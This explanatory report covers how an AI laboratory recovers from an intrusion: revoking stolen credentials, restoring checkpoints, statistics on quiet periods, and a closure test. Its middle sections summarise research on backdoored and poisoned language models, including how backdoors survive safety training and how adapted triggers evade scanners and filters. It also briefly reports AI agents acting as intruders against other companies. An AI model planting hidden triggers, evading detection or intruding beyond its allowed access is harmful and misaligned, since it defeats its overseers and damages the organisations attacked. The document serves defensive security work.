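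By the next afternoon, staff had reversed every change made by the accounts they knew the attacker had used. They then froze all non-critical code and examined the rest, in case the attacker had used other accounts. They scanned 1,200 repositories and reviewed 2,300 sets of changes in one critical repository alone. The review ended on 26 May, more than eight days after the freeze began, although the attacker had been able to change code for only about two and a half days. A repository could reopen only after staff had reviewed all of it and replaced its long-lived credentials.

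Grafana said in its summary that the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it, which seems to conflict with Grafana's having reversed malicious changes. Mandiant, an outside investigator, made the narrower finding that there was no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code delivered to users. Both statements fit the timeline if the malicious changes stayed in internal repositories.

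### OpenAI's signing certificates

OpenAI faced the problem of stolen signing keys that same week. Malware on two employees' devices took credentials from code repositories that also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and began re-signing all its apps with new certificates.

To find out whether a thief had already used the certificates, OpenAI reviewed Apple's past notarisations of its Mac apps. It found none that it didn't expect and concluded that no unexpected signing had occurred. The review can't fully support that conclusion, because someone with the private key can sign a program on their own computer, and Apple will have no record of it unless they submit the program for notarisation. OpenAI also did not explain how it had checked its published software for unauthorised changes.

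OpenAI delayed fully revoking the Mac certificate until 12 June because it feared this would block genuine apps. It argued that the block on new notarisations limited the risk of waiting, since macOS would refuse to open a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

The fear of disruption seems justified. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, an undated thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reports finding OpenAI's Codex app in the trash. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about an earlier certificate problem. One user's report doesn't establish the cause, but it fits OpenAI's warning that older versions of its Mac apps might stop working once it revoked the certificate.

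The notarisation argument is good but applies only to Macs. Windows has no equivalent approval, so a malicious Windows program signed with the stolen certificate could have appeared to come from OpenAI until the certificate was revoked. OpenAI gave no date for the revocation. The risk on phones was smaller, because most people install apps from Apple's or Google's store, and a signing key alone doesn't let a thief publish there.

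On Macs, the remaining risk was that a thief would persuade people to override the warning and open a fake app. Some companies keep lists of permitted apps, which may identify a developer by a Team ID that Apple assigns. According to an OpenAI help page, its Team ID stayed the same when the certificate changed. A list based on that ID alone would therefore also allow a fake app signed with the old certificate, and the company would depend on notarisation to stop it. Even so, the delay in revoking the certificate was reasonable for Macs, because a thief would have had to get each victim past a warning, whereas revoking at once could have stopped genuine apps for many users.

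OpenAI's choice of where to keep the certificates is harder to defend, since it had just replaced one. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how, on 31 March, the job that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library. The job had referred to outside code by a movable label instead of a hash, the same weakness that exposed Trivy's users when attackers moved its version tags. OpenAI thought the certificate had probably not been stolen, but replaced it anyway and revoked the old one on 8 May. The TanStack attack exposed the replacement three days later.

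A laboratory can keep a signing key in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures while they had access, but couldn't take the key, and the device's log would show what it had signed.

### Why tests can't clear a model

If a checkpoint has no trustworthy earlier hash, the laboratory can't rely on testing whether the model behaves normally, because such tests are very unlikely to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so a million random ones have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including it.

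Further training may not remove a backdoor either. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors they had trained into models survived later safety training. They did not establish how much data an attacker would have to alter to plant one.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model by changing very little of its training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model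 size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

A laboratory is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents by reading samples. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and staff read 10,000 at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. If the laboratory recorded hashes of its files before the intrusion, comparing them with the current hashes would reveal every file that has changed since.

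But 250 documents is not a general figure for planting a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choice, through the whole training process. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary text, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% in the smallest (0.6 billion). A rarer kind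 of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

That poison contained about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. But the poisoned models were hard to recognise, because they scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

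Other results suggest that some poison does fade. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text made models favour one answer over another. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest less than 15%. A possible explanation is that ordinary training can correct a general preference but seldom includes the trigger needed to correct a backdoor. Neither trend can be safely extended to current frontier models, which are far larger than all the models tested.

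These studies mostly model an outsider who plants documents and hopes the laboratory collects them. An intruder who can write to the training data does not need to keep the number of altered documents small, and can target later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and a few altered examples make up a larger share.

### Scanning for hidden triggers

Researchers have built tools that look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A Microsoft scanner has a model generate text freely, which may reveal a memorised trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

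The method is weaker when the trigger is a theme rather than an exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to that theme.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read trigger words directly from the weights of two small models, without running them. The method found a correct word in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. A scan that finds a trigger is valuable because the laboratory can try the trigger and see what the model does. A clean scan provides little assurance if the intruder was skilled enough to know about the scanner.

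Filtering suspect data is similarly unreliable. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) altered data for the later stages of training so that models developed a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion. The effect survived 11 kinds of filtering and cleaning, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Its strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the bias. If an intruder may have altered a dataset, restoring an older copy is safer than trying to clean the current one.

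### Choosing what to restore

Ruth's laboratory should restore a checkpoint from before nine on Monday morning, when the attacker got into her team's code, even though nobody used her SSH key until 23:40. Altered training code could have changed the weights during the day without any login to the cluster. If the last earlier checkpoint dates from 06:00 and its hash matches the record in separate storage, the laboratory can resume from there, using Sunday night's code and data. It would lose all the training since then, nearly 28 hours by the time responders closed the attacker's connection on Tuesday.

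A laboratory could accept that loss, but after a 122-day intrusion, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, restoring a copy from before it began could mean abandoning the whole training run. The laboratory could instead repeat the training between some of the saved checkpoints on clean machines and check that each repeated interval ends close to the next checkpoint. But if the attacker altered the weights in one of 100 intervals, repeating ten at random has only a 10% chance of including the altered one, and a small alteration might be mistaken for a rounding difference.

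A laboratory that keeps a suspect model can still limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a restricted environment with as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm high-risk commands. These limits can stop a harmful command even if nobody finds the trigger. They help less against a model that gives subtly bad advice or writes code with hidden flaws, because the harm may look like ordinary work.

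## How long must systems stay quiet before it counts as evidence?

Ruth's laboratory has revoked her credentials, deleted the attacker's passkey and gone back to an earlier checkpoint. A month then passes without an alarm. That is some evidence that the attacker is gone, but its strength depends on what an attacker with access would have done in that month and whether the laboratory would have noticed. An attacker who did nothing, or who only read files on the shared disk, which has no read log, would not have set off an alarm either.

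### What a quiet month is worth

Suppose 100 laboratories have just finished a clean-up, and attackers still have access at 20 of them. Each attacker does something that could give them away, such as logging in or copying a file, once every ten days on average, and the laboratory notices half of these actions. Over 30 days it would notice 1.5 on average, and if the actions come at random times, the chance that it notices none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. So about 4.5 of the 20 laboratories with an attacker have a quiet month, along with all 80 of the others. A laboratory that has had a quiet month therefore has about a 5% chance (4.5 in 84.5) of still having an attacker.

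The general formula is

P = p·e^(−rdt) / (p·e^(−rdt) + 1 − p)

where *P* is the probability that an attacker still has access after *t* quiet days, *p* is the same probability just after the clean-up, *r* is the number of actions the attacker takes each day, and *d* is the chance of detecting each one. The example uses *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. These are illustrative values, not measurements. After 90 quiet days they give about 0.3%.

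Better detection shortens the wait in proportion. The laboratory in the example needs 64 quiet days to get the probability down to 1%. It would need 36 if it noticed 90% of the attacker's actions, and 321 if it noticed 10%.

*d* is the chance that someone recognises the action for what it is, so an alert that staff dismiss, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, counts as a miss. This means a company can raise *d* without installing new sensors. For example, after its own July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

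The hardest value to choose is *p*, because the people estimating it are usually judging their own clean-up. If they start at 50% instead of 20%, the probability that an attacker remains after 30 quiet days is 18%. If they start at 5%, it is about 1%. With these values of *r* and *d*, a quiet month divides the odds that an attacker remains by about 4.5, whatever the odds were before, so staff who can't agree on *p* can still agree on how much the quiet month has changed the odds.

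### Attackers who wait

The formula assumes that every remaining attacker eventually does something the laboratory could notice. Suppose instead that a quarter of them, or five of the 20 in the example, stay dormant or act only where the laboratory can't see.

| Quiet days | Every remaining attacker acts | A quarter stay dormant or out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 14 | 11% | 13% |
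| 30 | 5% | 9% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 90 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 180 | 0.003% | 5.9% |

If some attackers are dormant, the probability that an attacker remains never falls below 5.9%, however long the laboratory waits. The five laboratories with a dormant attacker stay quiet indefinitely, as do the 80 clean ones, and five out of 85 is 5.9%. Almost all the benefit of waiting comes in the first three months.

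The quarter is also illustrative because nobody knows what share of attackers wait, but some do. Spies have installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, and Kutscher notes that it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. In the cases covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average.

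Criminals also have reasons to wait, since some groups break in only to sell the access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts the typical price at around $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. A stolen login may cause no activity between the theft and the sale.

Other footholds stay inactive until an employee triggers them. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), suspected North Korean attackers changed settings files in companies' code repositories so that opening Claude Code would download a backdoor. If nobody works in a repository for three months, a change like that could remain there the whole time without producing any suspicious activity.

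### Tests that can replace waiting

A search can find an account or key that an attacker added even while the attacker is dormant. Suppose a search would find 80% of whatever attackers have left behind, used or unused, and it finds nothing. In the example, that lowers the probability that attackers remain from 20% to just under 5% on the day the search ends. Without the search, it would take 32 quiet days to reach that level. The search also lowers the 5.9% limit to 1.2%.

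One such search checks old logs for details learned during the clean-up. By the end of the clean-up, Ruth's laboratory knows which addresses the attacker connected from and what they named their keys, so staff can look for both in the past year's logs. They can't search further back than the logs go. A match from March would show that the intrusion is months older than anyone thought, and that Sunday night's backup can't serve as the trusted state.

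Attackers change their addresses, so staff should also search for unusual behaviour. Mandiant recommends stack ranking, which means counting how many accounts take each kind of action and examining the rarest actions. The suspected North Korean group named its access tokens after Microsoft Copilot to blend in. A search for strange names could have missed them, but a list of the few accounts that created tokens that month might have exposed them.

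The laboratory can measure *d* instead of guessing it by staging test intrusions without warning the responders. An authorised employee could log in to a test account from an unfamiliar address, add a key to a cluster machine or read a dummy checkpoint at night. The laboratory then counts how many intrusions the responders notice. If they notice 10 out of 20, the best estimate of *d* is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%, so the probability after 30 quiet days could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. If they notice all 20, the laboratory can be 95% confident that *d* is at least 86% for intrusions like the ones it tested.

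An average score can hide a system where responders miss attacks. Suppose the responders noticed all ten tests in the email system and none of the ten on the shared disk. If half of the remaining attackers use only the disk, the probability in the example never falls below 11%, even though *d* still averages 50%. The laboratory should therefore score each system separately.

Staff also tend to test what they already know how to detect, which makes *d* look too high. Mandiant advises companies to test their defenses with a red team (a group that imitates attackers) that uses current methods, and to time how long the defenders take to respond.

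Finally, a team that had no part in the clean-up should try the old ways in, including every revoked credential, the original flaw, the supplier's connection and a phone call to the help desk. If any attempt succeeds, an attacker could still get in, however long the systems have been quiet. If every attempt fails, the laboratory has learned only about the routes it tested. METR (2026) had a security consultancy, Calif, check its findings and make a separate assessment after an attacker stole one of its keys to an AI company's models. The testers should record the time and account used for every attempt, or responders may dismiss a real attacker as part of the test.

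### When neither side can see who is in control

On some systems the laboratory can't see an attacker at all, but it can still reset those systems regularly. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game that helps to show how often. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither can see who has control until they move. Each player wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible without making too many moves, because every move lowers their score.

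Suppose the defender resets a server every 30 days and the attacker retakes it every 90 days, and each schedule starts at a random time that the other side doesn't know. After each attack, the next reset comes within 30 days, and after 15 days on average. The attacker therefore holds the server for an average of 15 days in every 90, or one sixth of the time. If the defender resets it every 10 days instead, the attacker's share falls to one eighteenth.

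The timing of resets should be hard to predict, because an attacker who knew the date of each one could strike just afterwards and hold the server for 30 days in every 90, twice the share in the example. In a follow-up paper, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, key rotation and the regular replacement of virtual machines.

The basic game leaves out several things that matter to an AI laboratory. It treats every reset as a complete success, whereas the Trivy attackers survived a rotation that missed some credentials. It also has only one resource, so an attacker can't use one machine to retake another. A later paper, *FlipThem*, extends the game to several resources. Finally, players gain in proportion to the time they hold the resource, but a thief with a fast connection can copy a checkpoint in a few hours, so cutting the attacker's average stay from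 15 days to five would do little to protect the weights. It would do more to protect a mailbox, where a spy learns something new every day.

### Dwell time and stolen credentials

Mandiant's dwell-time figures offer a rough check on the illustrative values. With *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, half of the active attackers would be caught within about 14 days. That happens to match the median dwell time across Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 days the year before. The median was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

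The table starts from a 20% chance that an attacker remains. It treats each median as the typical time to detect that attacker, and assumes the chance of detection is the same every day.

| Mandiant's 2025 cases | Median dwell time | Probability after 30 quiet days | After 90 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim found the intrusion | 9 days | 2% | 0.02% |
| All cases | 14 days | 5% | 0.3% |
| Outsider reported it | 25 days | 10% | 2% |
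| Espionage | 122 days | 17% | 13% |

Three quiet months are therefore strong evidence that a typical criminal is gone, but weak evidence that a spy is. At the espionage rate, the laboratory would need about 565 quiet days to reach 1%.

Detection after a clean-up could be faster than these medians suggest because staff are watching closely, or slower because the attacker knows this and may be more careful. True dwell times are probably longer than the medians, since Mandiant's sample covers only its own investigations and omits intrusions that nobody noticed. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans working under false identities, so the rise may not mean that attackers in general became stealthier.

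Estimates of how often attackers use stolen credentials vary with what each company counts. Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 9% of Mandiant's cases, as SecurityWeek reports, and in 13% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Verizon's figure fell from 22% a year earlier, partly because Verizon added a category for attackers who trick someone in a live conversation. Without that category, the newer figure would have been 16%. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that identity weaknesses, a much broader category, played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations.

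Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data. This is Verizon's most useful figure for a laboratory deciding how long to watch, because an attacker who came in through a software flaw may still return with a password they found inside.

Stolen credentials may also go unused for months. Verizon compared ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials. Among victims with a leak in the previous year, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public, and the other half had only older leaks. The comparison doesn't show that the attackers used the leaked credentials. Large organisations in the data had about 20 leaks a year and small ones seven, so many would have had a recent leak by chance.

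Verizon's sample is much larger than Mandiant's, covering more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, with data from almost 100 contributors. But it has a similar gap, as Verizon acknowledges, because many breaches go unreported and victims don't yet know about many others. Verizon also says ransomware may be overrepresented because criminals publicise their victims. Neither company gives separate figures for AI laboratories, and both samples end before the AI-driven attacks of 2026.

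### How soon attackers came back in 2026

Dwell time measures how long an attacker stays hidden, not how long a removed attacker takes to return. The best evidence on return times is the handful of 2026 cases with dates for both the removal and the return.

| Case | Clean-up or containment | Next intrusion | Interval | Same intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, first clean-up | 1 March | 19 March | 18 days | Yes |
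| Trivy, second clean-up | 19 March | 22 March | Just under 3 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's package service | 6 July | 8 July | Just under 47 hours | Yes, OpenAI's own agents |
| Fireworks AI | 6 October (start of containment) | 24 October | 18 days | Unknown |

Aqua Security's published Trivy timeline lists no events between 1 and 19 March. By the illustrative formula, after 17 quiet days there would still have been about a 10% chance that an attacker had access. A two-week quiet period would have ended before the attackers struck.

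All four intervals are shorter than 30 days, but they don't show that a 30-day quiet period is enough, because the table can include only intruders who came back and whom someone noticed. Anyone removed in October who plans to return in April is missing from it. OpenAI's interval also depended on when the company chose to restart its evaluations.

### Do AI-driven attackers shorten the wait?

AI tools let attackers do far more in a day, which should make a remaining attacker easier to notice. In November 2026, Google's researchers found that several AI attack frameworks used by intruders "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code.

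In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, or about 3,500 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. If a remaining attacker worked at that pace, and a defender had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of noticing each action, one quiet day would lower the probability that an attacker remains from 20% to 0.7%.

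In practice, an attacker's actions aren't independent chances of detection, because a monitoring tool that misses a command once will probably miss it the next thousand times. Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, suffered an attack through ARTEX, one of the frameworks Google described. The Block reports that the attacker got in on 26 October and reached production systems on 29 October, and that Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on 31 October. Detection took five days, compared with Mandiant's median of 14.

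Heavy use of a stolen key can also go unnoticed for weeks if nobody is measuring it. The attacker who stole METR's key used it for about three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. METR received no bill because it wasn't paying for the credits, and it says its usage dashboard left out some of the requests.

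Attacks are also getting faster, so a laboratory that relaxes too early may have about an hour to react when the attacker returns. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from entry to stealing data in 72 minutes, four times as fast as the year before. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

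AI-driven attacks probably shorten the useful part of the wait, but only for attackers who act. If every active attacker in the example revealed themselves within a week, a quiet laboratory would reach the 5.9% limit in a week instead of several months. Waiting longer would not lower that figure, because any attackers still hidden would be dormant or out of sight.

Google expects the noisy tools to become stealthier, and suspected Chinese espionage groups are among those experimenting with them. The tools are changing quickly. In September Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by November it had found one that wrote and launched attacks without human involvement.

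AI also makes it easier for attackers to wait. Google found a server where an automated system was organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets. A system like that could test each secret once a month at almost no cost. If a laboratory had a 10% chance of noticing each test, 90 quiet days would lower the probability that an attacker remains from 20% to only about 16%. The laboratory can improve its chances of noticing by recording failed logins as well as successful ones, because a program working through a list of stolen secrets will probably try the revoked ones too.

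## When may an incident be declared closed?

However long Ruth's laboratory waits, some chance remains that the attacker still has access. Someone has to decide when that chance is low enough to declare the incident closed. Once it is closed, responders go back to other work, temporary restrictions end, and an odd login by someone on Ruth's team no longer prompts an immediate phone call.

### What the standards ask for

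The main US guide is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced the agency's 2012 handbook. NIST organised the guide around its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which lists outcomes that an organisation's security work should achieve. Four of these outcomes matter most for closing an incident.

| Outcome in the framework | What NIST adds | What the organisation has to decide |
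|---|---|---|
| Contain the incident | Stop it from expanding | Which signs would show that it has stopped |
| Eradicate the incident | Remove persistence and entry points, and identify every affected machine and service | How thorough the search has to be |
| Verify restored systems | Look for signs of compromise and fix the root cause before use | Which checks to run, and against which trusted copy |
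| Declare the end of recovery "based on criteria" | Write an after-action report | The criteria |

A laboratory could follow NIST's incident response guide and still end its recovery on a weak criterion, such as a week without alarms. NIST explains that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed publication to cover them. That is reasonable, since a test written for a hospital would be of little use on a training cluster.

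In its guide, NIST advises responders to look for signs of the attacker on other likely targets as well as the machines they know were compromised, because a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere indefinitely. It also warns that the organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods never become fully clear.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US civilian government agencies, come closer to defining when an incident can be closed. Containment ends when responders find no new signs of compromise. After eradication, they keep monitoring, and if the attacker reappears, they contain the new activity and return to the analysis stage. CISA also suggests an independent test or review before an agency concludes that operations are back to normal.

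An agency can't close a serious incident on its own. It sends CISA a completed checklist and a report, and CISA can then close the case, require more work, ask for logs or recommend outside responders. The playbook tells agencies to allow "adequate time" to make sure that no persistence remains, but doesn't specify how many days.

*CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* (Goldstein, 2021) announced guidance for victims of the SolarWinds campaign on reducing the chance that an attacker keeps a foothold. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (CISA, 2025) introduced a tool that builds an eviction plan by matching countermeasures from a database to what the attacker did. The countermeasures CISA lists include revoking Microsoft 365 refresh tokens and removing suspicious login devices from an account. The tool is for containment and eviction,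 so the laboratory still needs its own test of whether those steps worked.

NIST released *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. It planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The profile uses the same framework outcomes as the general guide.

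The closest thing to a restart test for AI developers is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices from October. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for AI.) The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practice on recovery. Before restarting its agents, a developer should confirm that its monitoring, logging and shutdown controls work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and record its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

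These practices cover AI agents that act without instructions, so they don't apply directly to a human thief using Ruth's session. An executive at the security company Mitiga says in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the recommended monitoring leaves out logins, app permissions and API tokens. This criticism of the monitoring is fair, but the practices do tell developers to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed.

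### Contained in August, robbed until October

The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass shows that an incident declared contained may not be over. On 25 August LastPass told customers that an intruder had used a developer's account to take source code and technical information, and that it had contained the incident. On 15 September it reported that it had completed its investigation with Mandiant and found four days of intruder activity in August.

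LastPass later reported that the attacker was still active when it published both statements. From 12 August to 26 October, the attacker explored the company's cloud storage and copied data from it, using information stolen in the first attack that LastPass had not finished replacing. The attacker still needed decryption keys, which only four engineers could access, so they infected one engineer's home computer and captured the master password to his work vault. They stole backups of customers' password vaults, in which much of the data was encrypted but the website addresses were not.

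LastPass may well have contained the intrusion into its development systems, but the attacker no longer needed those systems because the stolen information helped them attack LastPass's storage. Logs recorded the attacker's activity there, but it was hard to tell from normal work because the attacker was using an employee's valid credentials. A laboratory therefore has to work out what each stolen document could help an attacker do next, and also watch the systems it could expose.

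It also helps to have separate words for how far the response has got:

- **Contained** means that responders have cut every route they know of and see no new signs of the attacker. The affected systems stay out of use.
- **Restored under watch** means that people are working on rebuilt or checked systems, with extra monitoring and restrictions. The laboratory assumes that the attacker may still be there.
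- **Closed** means that named people have signed all four claims, the quiet period is over, and someone has either removed each temporary restriction or made it permanent.

By these definitions, LastPass could at most have called its development systems contained in August. The cloud storage was not contained at all.

### A closure test

The test below is a synthesis, not an existing standard. For each of the four claims, it specifies evidence that a named person can sign. The last claim is narrower than "the attacker altered nothing" because a laboratory can't prove, and doesn't need to prove, that files it has thrown away were unaltered.

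| Claim | Evidence required | Who signs | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen credentials no longer work | A list of every credential the attacker could have reached, checked against the issuers' registers, with a dated refusal for each | An engineer who did none of the revoking | An old credential works, or staff find one that was not on the list |
| The attacker has no other access | An explanation for every change since the trusted state, a failed attempt on each old way in, and a quiet period with a measured detection rate | The head of a team that took no part in the clean-up | Staff find an account, key or job that nobody can explain, or a deleted one comes back |
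| The laboratory knows what the attacker read or copied | "Yes", "no" or "unknown" for each sensitive system, with proof that the log behind each "no" was working | The lead investigator and the owner of the data | Stolen material turns up that the laboratory had not counted as lost |
| Nothing the attacker altered is still in use | Hashes that match records from before the first exposure, or a rebuild from a trusted copy | The owner of the training run and the keeper of the separate hash records | A hash fails to match, or nobody can account for a code change |

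For credentials that staff can't try directly, such as a browser session, the evidence is the application's own list of open sessions.

Some questions about an incident will never be answered. A laboratory can accept this for past events if it acts as though the worst plausible answer were true, as Cloudflare did in 2023 when it treated 76 code repositories as stolen. Uncertainty about a system still in use is different, because the laboratory can usually remove it by shutting down or rebuilding the system.

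| Claim | Unknown the laboratory may accept | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | None. If staff can't confirm that a credential has stopped working, they disable the account or replace the authority behind it | "Every service refused the old credentials on the dates listed." |
| Other access | A small remaining chance, with an estimate | "We searched these systems and found no remaining access. We did not search these others." |
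| What the attacker read | A gap in the logs, if the laboratory treats the material as lost | "The attacker could have read this file. We have no record that would show whether they did, so we are treating it as read." |
| Alterations | Changes to files that nobody will use again | "We can't tell whether the attacker changed the discarded checkpoint. Nothing now in use was made from it." |

Investigators should not write "we found no evidence of access" unless the next sentence names the record that would have contained the evidence. Otherwise, most readers will assume that a working log showed no access.

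Some discoveries reopen more of the case than others. If an old credential still works, the attacker could have been using it since the theft, so all four signatures lapse. If someone publishes a stolen file from before the clean-up, it may only add to the list of losses, but a file created afterwards means that someone got back in or never left.

### Ruth's case, from the first hour to closure

Ruth reports the link at 09:00 on Tuesday. By 09:05 the responders have disabled her account and revoked her refresh tokens. They also suspend the service account that runs her jobs, because it can open checkpoint storage. They copy the logs to a place the attacker can't reach. The cluster's login log shows a connection that was made with Ruth's SSH key at 23:40 on Monday and is still open. They close the connection at 09:40, remove her key from every machine and stop the training run.

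An access token issued just before the revocation could work until 10:34, so the incident is not yet contained. At 2 p.m., with no new sign of the attacker, the incident lead declares it contained.

That declaration lasts until Wednesday morning, when an engineer compares Ruth's account with Sunday night's backup and finds the passkey added at 11:20 on Monday. Ruth confirms by phone that it isn't hers. The passkey doesn't work while her account is disabled, but it would have let the attacker in once someone re-enabled the account. The responders follow CISA's rule and return to analysis. They find that nobody has used the passkey, delete it, check her close colleagues' accounts for others like it, and again declare the incident contained that evening.

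Meanwhile, other staff search Ruth's mail, chat and code for credentials and find 61 keys and passwords. They find two more, which everyone had forgotten, in the cloud provider's register of issued keys. On Thursday an engineer who did none of the revoking tries all 63, and one API key still works because a colleague had deleted a key with a similar name instead. Staff delete the right one and confirm from the provider's log that nobody has used it since Monday morning. Two hours later the engineer tries all 63 again, and none works.

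The training run restarts at noon on Friday from Monday's 06:00 checkpoint, with Sunday night's code and data. Before approving the restart, the executive in charge receives signed statements that the stolen credentials no longer work and that the checkpoint, code and data match their earlier hashes. The search for other access the attacker might have is also finished by then. The quiet period and the inquiry into what the attacker read can continue after training resumes.

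The cluster is now back in service under monitoring. Jobs can reach external networks only through a monitored gateway, and a second employee has to approve any read of a finished checkpoint. The shared disk now has a read log, which it lacked on Monday night.

The new log can't fill the old gap, but the network measurements and the cloud provider's records still put a limit on the loss.

The lead investigator writes:

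> Someone using a stolen key was on the training cluster from 23:40 on Monday to 09:40 on Tuesday. They could have read the checkpoint on the shared disk. The disk kept no read log, so we can't tell whether they did. At most 6 gigabytes left the cluster in that time, too little for a complete copy of the checkpoint. We are treating the team's code and all of Ruth's mail and chat as stolen.

The last sentence commits the laboratory to plan as though a rival has its training methods and a phisher knows how Ruth's colleagues write. This matters because 6 gigabytes is plenty for code, and the attacker could also have copied the code through Ruth's browser session.

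The laboratory can close the case with this gap because filling it would change little. Even if the attacker did read the checkpoint, they didn't leave with a working model. If the network measurements had also been missing, the laboratory couldn't have ruled out the loss of the whole model. It could still have closed the case eventually, but only as a suspected theft of weights, and only after telling its board and the authorities. Any legal reporting deadlines run separately and may pass long before closure.

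On the twelfth day without signs of the attacker, someone tries Ruth's old SSH key from an unfamiliar address and the cluster rejects it. A rejected login doesn't reopen the case, but it shows that somebody still has the key. The responders check every other system that address has connected to and find nothing suspicious.

The executive closes the incident on a Monday, 31 days after the restart. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a search that would find 80% of footholds, followed by 30 quiet days, leaves about a 2% chance that an attacker remains, even if a quarter of attackers stay dormant. The executive records the 2% as the accepted risk. The alarms on the 63 old credentials stay on after closure because they cost almost nothing to run.

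### Who should decide

The team that wants its cluster back should not decide alone when to close an incident. It loses work every day the cluster is idle, while a later theft may harm another part of the company. The security team may be too confident because it is judging its own clean-up, or too cautious because people will blame it for a second breach but not for a late model.

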